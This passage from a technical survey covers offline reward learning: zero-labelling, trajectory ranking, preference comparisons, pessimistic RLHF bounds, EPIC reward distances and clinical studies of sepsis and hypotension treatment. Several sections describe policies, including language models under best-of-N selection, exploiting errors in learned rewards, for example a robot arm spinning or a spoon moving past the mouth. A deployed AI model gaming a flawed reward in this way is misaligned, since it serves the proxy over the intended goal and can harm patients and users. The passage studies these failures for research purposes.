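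These numbers do not include the 59 to 101 other episodes per task that Konyushkova and colleagues annotated to choose among reward models, so the reduction in annotation work is smaller than it appears. For the insertion task, they used 16 annotated episodes to train the reward models and 101 to choose among them.

### Labelling the rest with zero

In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) keep the true rewards on the labelled records and give every other record the lowest possible reward, which they set at zero. This method does not need a reward model.

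Giving unlabelled records a reward of zero is harmless when the same share of records is labelled for every state and action. If that share is 1%, the average reward in the combined data is 1% of the true reward everywhere, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The extra records still help the learner work out where actions lead. Problems arise when the labelled share varies, because a good action found only in unlabelled records then appears to earn no reward. In Yu and colleagues' bound, the loss from wrong labels grows in proportion to the length of the task, while the loss from having too little data grows with its square. Zero labels are therefore most useful in long tasks with few labelled records.

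The table shows scores for hopper, the one-legged robot, with 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled only | Rest labelled zero | Rest labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
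| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |

In the third row, the zeros caused the drop, since correct labels raise the score and zeros lower it. In the second row, correct labels are no better than zeros, so the extra data must have caused the drop. Yu and colleagues reduce both problems by keeping only unlabelled transitions whose pessimistic value is high compared with that of the labelled ones. This raises the score to 78.1 in the second row and 33.2 in the third.

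The survival instinct is also strongest on Hopper, so a good score there with zero rewards is weak evidence. A maze task for a four-legged robot is more informative. Training on the labelled data alone scored 17, and adding the unlabelled data scored 83, whether its rewards were set to zero or labelled correctly. Three methods that learned a reward from the labelled data all scored 0.

Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a label of zero can only be too low, whereas a learned reward is sometimes too high, and a policy trained to maximise it will favour actions whose rewards are overestimated. Learned rewards did better on a door-closing task for a robot arm, where using a reward model led to success 99% of the time, compared with 12% for zeros.

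### Ranking whole trajectories

A reviewer who cannot demonstrate a task can often still tell which of two attempts was better. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, want to train video-game characters on recordings of players with very different levels of skill. They rank some of the recorded trajectories and fit a reward to the rankings with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(τ₂ preferred to τ₁) = exp(r(τ₂)) / [exp(r(τ₁)) + exp(r(τ₂))]

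Here r(τ) is the total learned reward of trajectory τ. If τ₂'s total reward is higher by 1, this means that people prefer τ₂ 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Training uses short segments cut at random from the trajectories, and each segment gets the rank of the trajectory it came from. A few seconds of excellent play in a poor game therefore count as poor, and the method depends on such errors averaging out.

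The researchers label all the data with this reward and train a policy with TD3+BC. The next table shows the total scores across 12 D4RL datasets and one dataset from a 3D game.

| Reward | Total score |
|---|---|
| TROFI | 1,052 |
| True reward | 1,026 |
| ORIL | 837 |
| Constant | 468 |
| Random | 318 |

ORIL did worst when all the data came from experts. On halfcheetah's expert data, it scored 19, while cloning scored 105. With only expert data, the demonstrations and the unlabelled records contain the same behaviour, so any difference the classifier finds between them is spurious. A ranking method does not have to assume that unlabelled records are worse than the demonstrations.

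Ranking only 5% of the trajectories (about ten for hopper) usually reduced performance only slightly. However, a program produced the rankings from the true returns, and Sestini and colleagues tried noisy rankings on only two datasets. They also chose the number of ranked trajectories for each dataset in preliminary experiments. It is not yet known how well the method works with real players' judgements.

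It is odd that a policy trained on a learned reward would outscore one trained on the true reward, since the scores are based on the true reward. Sestini and colleagues suggest that the learned reward made the value function easier to learn. On halfcheetah's medium data, the correlation between the estimated values and the actual discounted rewards was 0.56 with TROFI's reward and 0.14 with the true one. Rescaling the true reward also improved the policy. The advantage therefore seems to come from easier optimisation, and isn't evidence that the learned reward captured the task better.

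### Comparing recorded segments

In OPRL, the method from *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* by Shin and colleagues, a person compares pairs of short segments from the logged data. OPRL trains several reward models from different random starting points and picks the next pair by how much their predictions differ. If a share p of the models scores one segment higher, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is highest when the models split evenly. Since the segments already exist, nobody has to run a robot or a simulator to produce them.

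Before testing OPRL, Shin and colleagues checked whether the standard benchmarks needed a good reward. They trained policies with the true reward, with its dataset average at every step, and with zero at every step. The table gives some results for the AWR algorithm.

| Dataset | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 0% |
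| Halfcheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | 0% |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 670 | 402 | 561 | 11% |
| Halfcheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 | 20% |
| Traffic merging, random | 160 | 85 | 86 | 58% |
| Ball in a small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 87% |
| Ball in a medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 86% |

The loss is the amount by which the true reward's score exceeds the best alternative's, divided by the amount by which it exceeds the worst's. The alternatives include a baseline labelled "random", whose score is the same for every dataset of a given robot. Shin and colleagues kept the datasets with a loss of about 20% or more, which were the last four in the table and one of a robot arm working in a kitchen. The kitchen dataset is a doubtful choice, because its score was 0.3 with both the true reward and a reward of zero. The mazes are the clearest cases, because the data show a ball travelling to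 many places and only the reward identifies the right one.

Expert data need no reward here because AWR with zero rewards amounts to behaviour cloning. This does not hold for every algorithm. In Sestini and colleagues' experiments, TD3+BC scored 96 on halfcheetah's expert data with the true reward and only 11 with a constant one. Training on wrong rewards is therefore a useful control only if it uses the same algorithm as the main experiment.

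On the informative tasks, OPRL needed few comparisons. In the small maze, a policy trained with 15 comparisons came close to one trained on a million true rewards. In the medium maze, 15 comparisons gave about 86% of the improvement over a random policy. Halfcheetah has more variables to observe, and even with 150 comparisons the policy did not quite match one trained on the true reward. Choosing pairs by disagreement usually beat choosing them at random, though not in the traffic task.

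A program answered most of these comparisons by checking which segment had the higher true return. In a pilot study with six people, the learned policy scored 123 in the medium maze, compared with 135 with the true reward. Each participant had compared 100 random pairs, which served as the pool for the active method, so people gave far more than 15 answers.

Comparisons can also teach behaviour that no recording shows in full. OPRL learned from 1,000 random recordings of a pole on a cart to keep the pole balanced and in view for 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the data. In another test, an agent learned from 25 comparisons to take a longer route around a forbidden part of a maze.

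The newer *OPRIDE* (2026) chooses comparisons for their relevance to the final policy. It first finds policies that score well under a pessimistic estimate, then queries a reviewer about the two whose relative value is most uncertain. This avoids using the reviewer's time on differences between behaviours that the learner would never choose.

### Accurate labels and bad policies

Comparing a reward model's labels with a person's on unseen records can miss serious errors, because a policy may concentrate on the few cases in which the model is wrong, as with the learned simulators described earlier. Suppose that 20 patients out of 10,000 came off the ventilator on the first day, and a reward model wrongly gives these cases the highest scores. If all its other labels are correct, the model is 99.8% accurate, but a policy that maximised its reward would take every patient off the ventilator on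 the first day.

Accuracy can also mislead when successful time steps are rare, because a model that labels every step a failure is highly accurate but gives the policy nothing to learn from. Konyushkova and colleagues therefore used measures such as precision, the share of steps labelled successful that were in fact successful. These measures correlated with the quality of the final policy, but not closely enough to pick the best reward model in advance. Some reward models for the insertion task scored badly but still produced good policies.

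The choice of offline algorithm also matters. With the true reward, D4PG did reasonably well on two of the four robot-arm tasks and made some progress on the others. With a learned reward, it failed on all four, while CRR did almost as well as with the true reward. Konyushkova and colleagues suggest that CRR is more robust because it uses the reward only to decide which recorded actions to copy. D4PG searches for whatever action has the highest estimated value, which gives it more opportunity to exploit errors. A reward model that is good enough for one algorithm may therefore be useless for another, and retraining a policy on it tests the reward model and the algorithm together.

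### When the best-fitting reward fails

Collecting more comparisons does not always help. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study learners that choose the reward under which the recorded preferences are most likely. They prove that on one problem with only four actions, such a learner loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. On the same problem, a pessimistic learner's loss shrinks as 1/√n with high probability, where n is the number of comparisons.

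For example, suppose reviewers compare treatment plans A and B 1,000 times and prefer A 73% of the time, which implies that A's reward is higher by 1. They compare C with B only once, and C wins. The reward function that makes this result most likely puts C as far above B as the model allows. If the model allows a gap of 3, the learner chooses C. If C's true reward is 1 lower than B's, C wins a single comparison 27% of the time, and choosing it then gives 2 less reward than choosing A. The average loss is about 0.54, and more comparisons of A with B would not reduce it.

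The pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty that depends on how well the comparisons cover each plan. Relative to B, a plan's penalty is c/√m, where m is the number of times reviewers have compared that plan with B. The table uses c = 4.

| Plan | Comparisons with B | Estimated lead over B | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| B | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

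The general result covers rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. Let φ* be the average features of the best policy's actions, v a reference point such as the most common features in the data, and x_i the difference in features between the two options in comparison i. Leaving out a small stabilising term, the loss is at most a constant times

√((d + ln(1/δ))/n) × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖, where Σ = (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ

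and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The factor on the right is the coverage condition. It is moderate if the options that reviewers compared differed in the same ways as the best policy differs from the reference point. As with ordinary pessimism, only one good policy needs this coverage.

The accuracy of a learned reward depends on coverage by comparisons, which can be much worse than coverage by records. For example, a hospital may have thousands of records of lightly sedated patients, but if the two patients in each comparison were always equally sedated, the comparisons contain no evidence about how much sedation matters.

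In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) extend the guarantee to much more general rewards, including those defined only over whole trajectories. Their algorithm optimizes a policy against the worst reward that still fits the comparisons reasonably well, and that policy can perform nearly as well as any policy the data cover. They also prove that some coverage of this kind is necessary.

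Pessimism corrects only for a shortage of data, so it would not help if the reviewers preferred plan A because its charts were tidier.

### Unfamiliar answers from language models

Rewards fitted to a fixed set of comparisons are most widely used to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to these choices by maximum likelihood, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. The choices depend only on differences in reward, so the data cannot determine the reward's overall level. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Zhu and colleagues argue that their result gives a theoretical reason for such a penalty,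 because the penalty keeps the model near answers that the comparisons cover.

A reward model can fail in the same way even if the language model isn't trained any further. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers and the program returns the one with the highest learned reward. A larger N raises the chance of finding a good answer, but also of finding a bad one that the reward model overrates.

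Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reduce the score of unfamiliar answers. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using typical answers from the language model. The prediction error tends to be small for answers like these and large for unusual ones, so the program picks the answer with the highest

r(x,y) − λ ‖P(x,y) − T(x,y)‖²

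Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the learned reward, T the reward model's representation and P the prediction. The idea reverses a method from online learning, where researchers reward prediction error to make an agent explore.

The test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with up to N = 512 answers per question. The second network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

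| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty almost eliminated the decline and raised the best accuracy. On the two harder tests, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked better. The reward model evidently made the choice of answers worse on those tests, and a penalty could only partly offset this.

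However, a familiar answer is not necessarily a good one. In one of the researchers' examples, the reward model gave a higher score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, while the penalty was lower for a short, correct answer that followed it. Part of the gain may therefore come from better formatting. The penalty also measures distance from the language model's usual answers, whereas Zhu and colleagues' penalty depends on which answers people compared. An answer can be typical of the language model and still have a feature that no reviewer judged.

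Predicting the representation more accurately did not improve the results. The networks with the lowest prediction error did slightly worse at N = 512, apparently because they also predicted unusual answers well. The best value of λ depends on how reliable the reward model is, and the researchers needed the correct answers to find that value.

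## Testing whether a learned reward captures the intended behaviour

Many of the methods described so far train a policy and a reward together and are evaluated by how well the policy performs. A high score is good evidence that the policy works, but only weak evidence that the reward is accurate. The reward keeps changing during joint training, and it only has to help improve the current policy. The final reward may therefore be accurate only for the final policy's behaviour.

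In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give an example in which a simulated point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Among other methods, they tried adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a classifier to tell the policy's moves from the expert's and uses its output as the reward. The table gives average returns under the true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better.

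| Source of the reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Reward labels | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

By the measure in the first column, AIRL did as well as training on the true reward, but new policies trained on the final rewards it learned failed even in the original maze.

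Whether a learned reward captures the intended behaviour matters if a hospital wants to train a new policy on that reward next year, or to read it as an account of what its clinicians want. Someone who only wants a policy for the same maze can discard the reward once they have the policy.

### Training a new policy from scratch

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used retraining as the main test. They call the original policy the sampler because it produces the behaviour that people compare. They then freeze the learned reward and use it to train a relearner, a new policy that starts from random behaviour. Finally, they score both policies on the true reward.

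Their main experiment used halfcheetah, the two-legged running robot. A program judged 2,000 comparisons between short segments over 50 rounds. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward.

Longer training improved the samplers (the policies trained alongside the reward model) but worsened the relearners (new policies trained from scratch on the finished reward model). McKinney and colleagues suggest that a sampler trained for longer soon runs fast nearly all the time, so most comparisons are between good running and slightly better running. A relearner starts out unable to run, and the reward model has seen few comparisons that would help it learn. When the samplers trained for only 1 million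 steps, the comparisons covered the whole range of skill.

If this explanation is right, it is a problem for rewards learned from clinicians' records, which consist mostly of competent care. But the effect did not appear in a small grid world, where longer practice did not hurt the relearners.

A larger grid, with an inside room and an outside room, showed a different fault. The agent earns reward for staying inside, and the samplers mostly stayed there, so few comparisons covered the outside. A single reward network sometimes gave very high rewards to outside squares. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, because the networks rarely made the same mistake about the same square. The samplers' own scores hardly changed,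 so the usual evaluation would not have revealed the difference.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses a similar test to correct a designer's reward. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, and people compare that policy's behaviour with a reference policy's. The method then learns a correction, which at first mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that people reject.

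With a fixed dataset, nobody can produce such behaviour or score a relearner on the true reward. Even a good relearner would be weak evidence that the learned reward is right, because the wrong-reward controls showed that a pessimistic offline algorithm can also do well under a meaningless reward. A hospital could still train several policies on the learned reward and compare their recommendations. Large disagreements would be a warning, but agreement might only mean that pessimism had kept every policy close to current practice.

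### Rewards that track the wrong feature

A reward model can also go wrong by relying on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem, known as causal confusion, in simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. The spoon nearly always approached from the front in the training data, so the distance to the mouth fitted the comparisons about as well as the signed difference in position, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The model learned the signed difference, and the resulting policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

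The researchers trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons and tested it on new ones. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned reward of first policy | Learned reward of second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
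| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 | 124 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns rule out poor training as the explanation. The learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so the learning algorithm had successfully optimised the reward it was given. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the policy spun the arm much faster than any recorded arm, so the slight correlation produced a large learned reward.

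Accuracy was a poor predictor of policy quality in other tests too. When the simulated users made mistakes, some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%. More data raised success on the feeding task from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with the full set, but made almost no difference on the scratching task.

Missing information reduced performance the most. When the reward model's input left out the food's location, the feeding policy succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the location was included. Yet a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that input. In medicine, a patient's chart may therefore contain enough information to choose doses but too little to learn what the doses were meant to achieve.

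Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for behaviour outside the reward model's training data. This made performance even worse, because the penalty was itself a learned function and the policy exploited its errors. These policies could interact freely with the environment during training, so the result is not direct evidence against pessimism in offline learning.

The robots failed even though their surroundings hadn't changed, but changing the surroundings can expose errors that would otherwise stay hidden. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, and appears aligned. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

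Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks with misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water indicates success, but the water also becomes calm if the agent stops anywhere else. In the other three, the goal's position or colour follows a pattern in 90% of the training worlds, and the test worlds remove that pattern. For example, most keys are yellow in training but can be any colour in the test.

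Chen and colleagues learned each reward offline and then trained a policy on it online. Whether a run failed depended a good deal on chance. In one water task, the standard method averaged a return of 8.7 over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.8, because it learned the real goal with some seeds and learned to calm the water with others. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a method avoids confusion. Their method, which sorts recordings into a complete ranking, had the best average on five of the six tasks, but the statistical evidence for an improvement is modest. Every method did badly on the sixth task.

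A learned reward can also pass a test in a changed environment by luck. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward that matched the true one in training. Adding a second goal block distorted its values, but the reward still led to a good policy. In another case, a learned reward would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal. The test catches an error only when the change separates the right feature from the wrong one and alters which behaviour scores best.

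Both groups of researchers also examined the learned reward with saliency maps, which show how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly. Tien and colleagues found that the reward in the reaching task rose with joint speed. This check is one of the few that work offline, because it needs neither a simulator nor the true reward, but it does need someone who knows which inputs should matter and in which direction. In the feeding task, the map showed the reward responding to the spoon's position in the same direction almost throughout, whereas a correct reward would reverse direction once the spoon had passed the mouth.

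### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Another approach compares the learned reward with the intended one directly, without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other will not do, because rewards can look very different and still lead to the same behaviour. Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which has two steps. The first removes any potential-based shaping:

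C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If shaping has subtracted Φ(s) from the reward, the term −R(s,A,S′) adds it back, and the other terms cancel the rest. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

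The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. It is designed not to change when a reward is shaped, multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes EPIC as a pseudometric, meaning that two different functions can be at distance zero.

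EPIC can detect differences between rewards that retraining would miss. Gleave and colleagues give two rewards for a grid with a cliff. Both favour the same route if every move succeeds, so retraining in that world would show no difference. If the agent sometimes slips, one reward favours staying further from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

However, the result depends on which transitions are chosen. To demonstrate this, the researchers built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than reaching the goal does. They measured Mirage's distance from the true reward in the maze using three sets of transitions.

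| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | Return of a new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On expert moves, the Mirage reward is almost indistinguishable from the true reward, though it produces a very poor policy. Only the mixture contained enough visits to the faulty spot to reveal the problem. The other two rewards ranked in the same order on all three sets.

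Tien and colleagues found a less contrived reversal in the feeding task. On the data used for reward learning, a reward learned from noisy comparisons was closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.136) than one learned from perfect comparisons (0.165). On the states that policies visited in training, the reward learned from noisy comparisons was farther from the true reward (0.164, against 0.130).

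Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on the regret:

regret ≤ 16K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. K is a coverage ratio like the one defined earlier, but it uses the chosen set of transitions instead of the records. The bound is loose. With ‖R‖ = 1, γ = 0.99 and the ideal value K = 1, it allows a regret of up to 91 at a distance of 0.057, although the maze policy at that distance was nearly as good as one trained on the true reward.

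*STARC* (2023) proves that EPIC and similar metrics are not sound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee a small regret relative to what is at stake. For example, suppose a reward gives 1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one, then adds or subtracts 100 depending on a coin toss that no action affects. A second reward keeps the same coin toss but swaps the values for the two actions. The two rewards always favour opposite actions, yet their correlation is 0.9998 and their distance is 0.01. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds, because the coin toss makes ‖R‖ about 100.

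Another weakness of EPIC is that its first step pairs states with next states at random, including pairs that never occur, such as a car jumping across town. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward's values are unreliable for such pairs because they fall outside its training data.

All these measurements also need the true reward. When it is unavailable, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with one another, arguing that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be right. That is reasonable if the rewards come from different kinds of evidence. But rewards learned from the same hospital's records could be similar because they all reflect the same confounding and clinicians' habits.

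### Asking a doctor to read the reward

In medicine the intended reward is unknown, so researchers have to test a learned reward against some other standard. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, inferred what clinicians want when they treat low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors. They used MIMIC-III records of 16,502 intensive-care patients and divided each record into half-hour steps.

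The method adapts AIRL to fixed data. To simulate a treatment, it finds recorded patients in similar states who received that treatment and uses what happened next to one of them. It starts from a policy that imitates the clinicians, so the simulations stay near the data. The reward divides blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate into low, medium and high ranges and gives a value to each of the 243 combinations. Training pushes most of these values towards zero, leaving about 73 for a doctor to read.

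The first measure of success was how often the policy chose the same treatment as the clinicians for new patients. The imitation policy did so 73.7% of the time. After reward learning, the figure was 71.1% with an unrestricted reward and 64.4% with the readable one. Training adjusts the reward until the policy's treatments resemble the clinicians', so this measure is not an independent test of the reward. Using new patients guards against overfitting, but it does not show whether the reward describes the clinicians' goals or only their habits.

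The second measure was the opinion of one practising intensive-care doctor. He agreed that higher blood pressure and urine output should receive a higher reward. The learned boundary for low blood pressure was about 47, lower than he expected, but he thought this could make sense if doctors act at 55 to stop it falling to 47. He disagreed with some of the intermediate rewards, which penalised poor creatinine more than low blood pressure, even though these treatments do little for creatinine. The order of the intermediate rewards also varied between training runs, while the highest and lowest were stable.

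The doctor's opinion did not come from the treatment records, so it is a more independent check. But clinicians had already helped choose the five measurements, and people can easily find a reason for an odd number after seeing it. A stronger test would have mixed in a few altered rewards to see whether the doctor rejected them. The researchers could compare the learned reward with a known true reward only in toy tasks.

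### Inspecting individual patients

Ji and colleagues had clinical readers examine how a policy would treat particular patients. They rebuilt the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy described earlier, and used its learned model to simulate how patients would fare under its recommendations. They selected states where the policy recommends much more aggressive treatment than clinicians usually give, and patients for whom the model predicts a far better outcome than they actually had. They then compared five simulated courses for each patient with the medical notes.

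For one patient recovering well from heart surgery, the policy recommended restarting vasopressors and giving 848 mL of fluid, whereas clinicians most often gave 30 mL and no vasopressors. Clinicians had chosen the policy's treatment in only 6 of 632 records of that state, and all six patients survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 13 died. At that death rate, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time, so their survival is very weak evidence that the policy's treatment is better.

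The other patient died of lung damage from advanced cancer and pneumonia. All five simulations had him surviving, and two ended within four hours.

These cases led the researchers to check the whole dataset. In the simulations that ended in survival, 52.8% of patients left intensive care while still on vasopressors, compared with 4.9% in the training records. This happened partly because the training data cut long stays off after 20 steps and attached the patient's eventual outcome to the last step. Patients who were still critically ill therefore appeared to leave at once, and the model learned that such patients might leave at any moment.

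Ji and colleagues also examined the 100 states in which the policy's chosen treatment was rarest in the data. On average, the data contained 6 records per state of that treatment and 155 of the most common one. The most common treatment included no vasopressors in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended them in 87. Errors in the value estimates therefore probably explain at least some of the extra vasopressors the AI Clinician recommended.

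Success here meant finding problems that a clinician would recognise. This qualitative standard was independent of the reward, since the reward used only survival and the model's inputs excluded the notes. Most of the faults were in the model and the data preparation, but the cancer case also raised a question about the reward, because clinicians may already have been considering the patient's comfort while the policy was optimised for survival.

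The choice of cases limits what the method can find. Searching for aggressive treatment will not reveal a reward that leads to too little treatment, unless the second rule also selects the same patients. Readers may also overlook a mistake that matches their own practice, such as the heavy sedation in the earlier example. Because the cases are deliberately extreme, they cannot be used to estimate how often the policy goes wrong.

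### Learning from discharge summaries

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, a language model read patients' discharge summaries and scored each stay from 1 (a sudden death) to 5 (a good recovery). The researchers used the scores to compare patients, then fitted a reward to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. Their final dataset covered 25,370 intensive care stays.

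As a first check on the scores, three clinicians read 150 of the summaries. The language model agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.910 against 0.917 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that the model can score a summary as a clinician would, but it does not test whether the resulting reward credits the right treatment decisions, because each score describes a whole stay and the reward has to divide it among four-hour steps.

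Next, they correlated each patient's total reward with several outcomes. The table compares their learned reward with one based only on death or survival, and with a control reward learned from shuffled scores.

| Outcome | Reward from notes | Survival only | Shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days without organ support | 0.48 | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| Death | −0.57 | −0.64 | 0.03 |
| Condition implied by discharge destination | 0.59 | 0.41 | −0.02 |

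The control shows that the procedure does not produce such correlations from arbitrary scores. But the outcomes are not independent of the reward. The language model's instructions define scores 1 and 2 as deaths, list where the patient went after discharge as a factor to consider, and treat lasting dependence on dialysis or a ventilator as a poor result, so a reward learned from those scores ought to correlate with these outcomes.

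To compare the policies, the researchers measured how far clinicians' doses differed from each policy's recommendations for each patient. They then tested whether larger differences were associated with worse outcomes, after adjusting for age, severity and other factors on arrival. Using the same outcomes for every policy is fairer than scoring each policy by its own reward, although these outcomes still overlap with the scoring instructions. Agreement with the notes-based policy was associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock than agreement with the other policies. For deaths, the results were about the same for the notes-based and survival-based policies.

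The policy based on notes was also linked to the lowest use of fluids and vasopressors, but this is partly a result of how agreement is measured. The difference between a policy that never gives drugs and a clinician's doses is the size of those doses, so the patients whose treatment matches that policy most closely are, by definition, those who received the least. They are also probably healthier in ways that the adjustment misses. The study included a random policy as a control, but a policy of giving no drugs would have been harder to beat.

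The most independent check used 4,404 patients from a hospital in Amsterdam. The researchers applied a version of the reward there without retraining it, and it was still associated with the outcomes. They then trained new policies on the Amsterdam records, and these ranked in the same order, with smaller differences between them. The results are therefore unlikely to come from quirks of one American hospital's records, but confounding by severity could still affect both hospitals in the same way.
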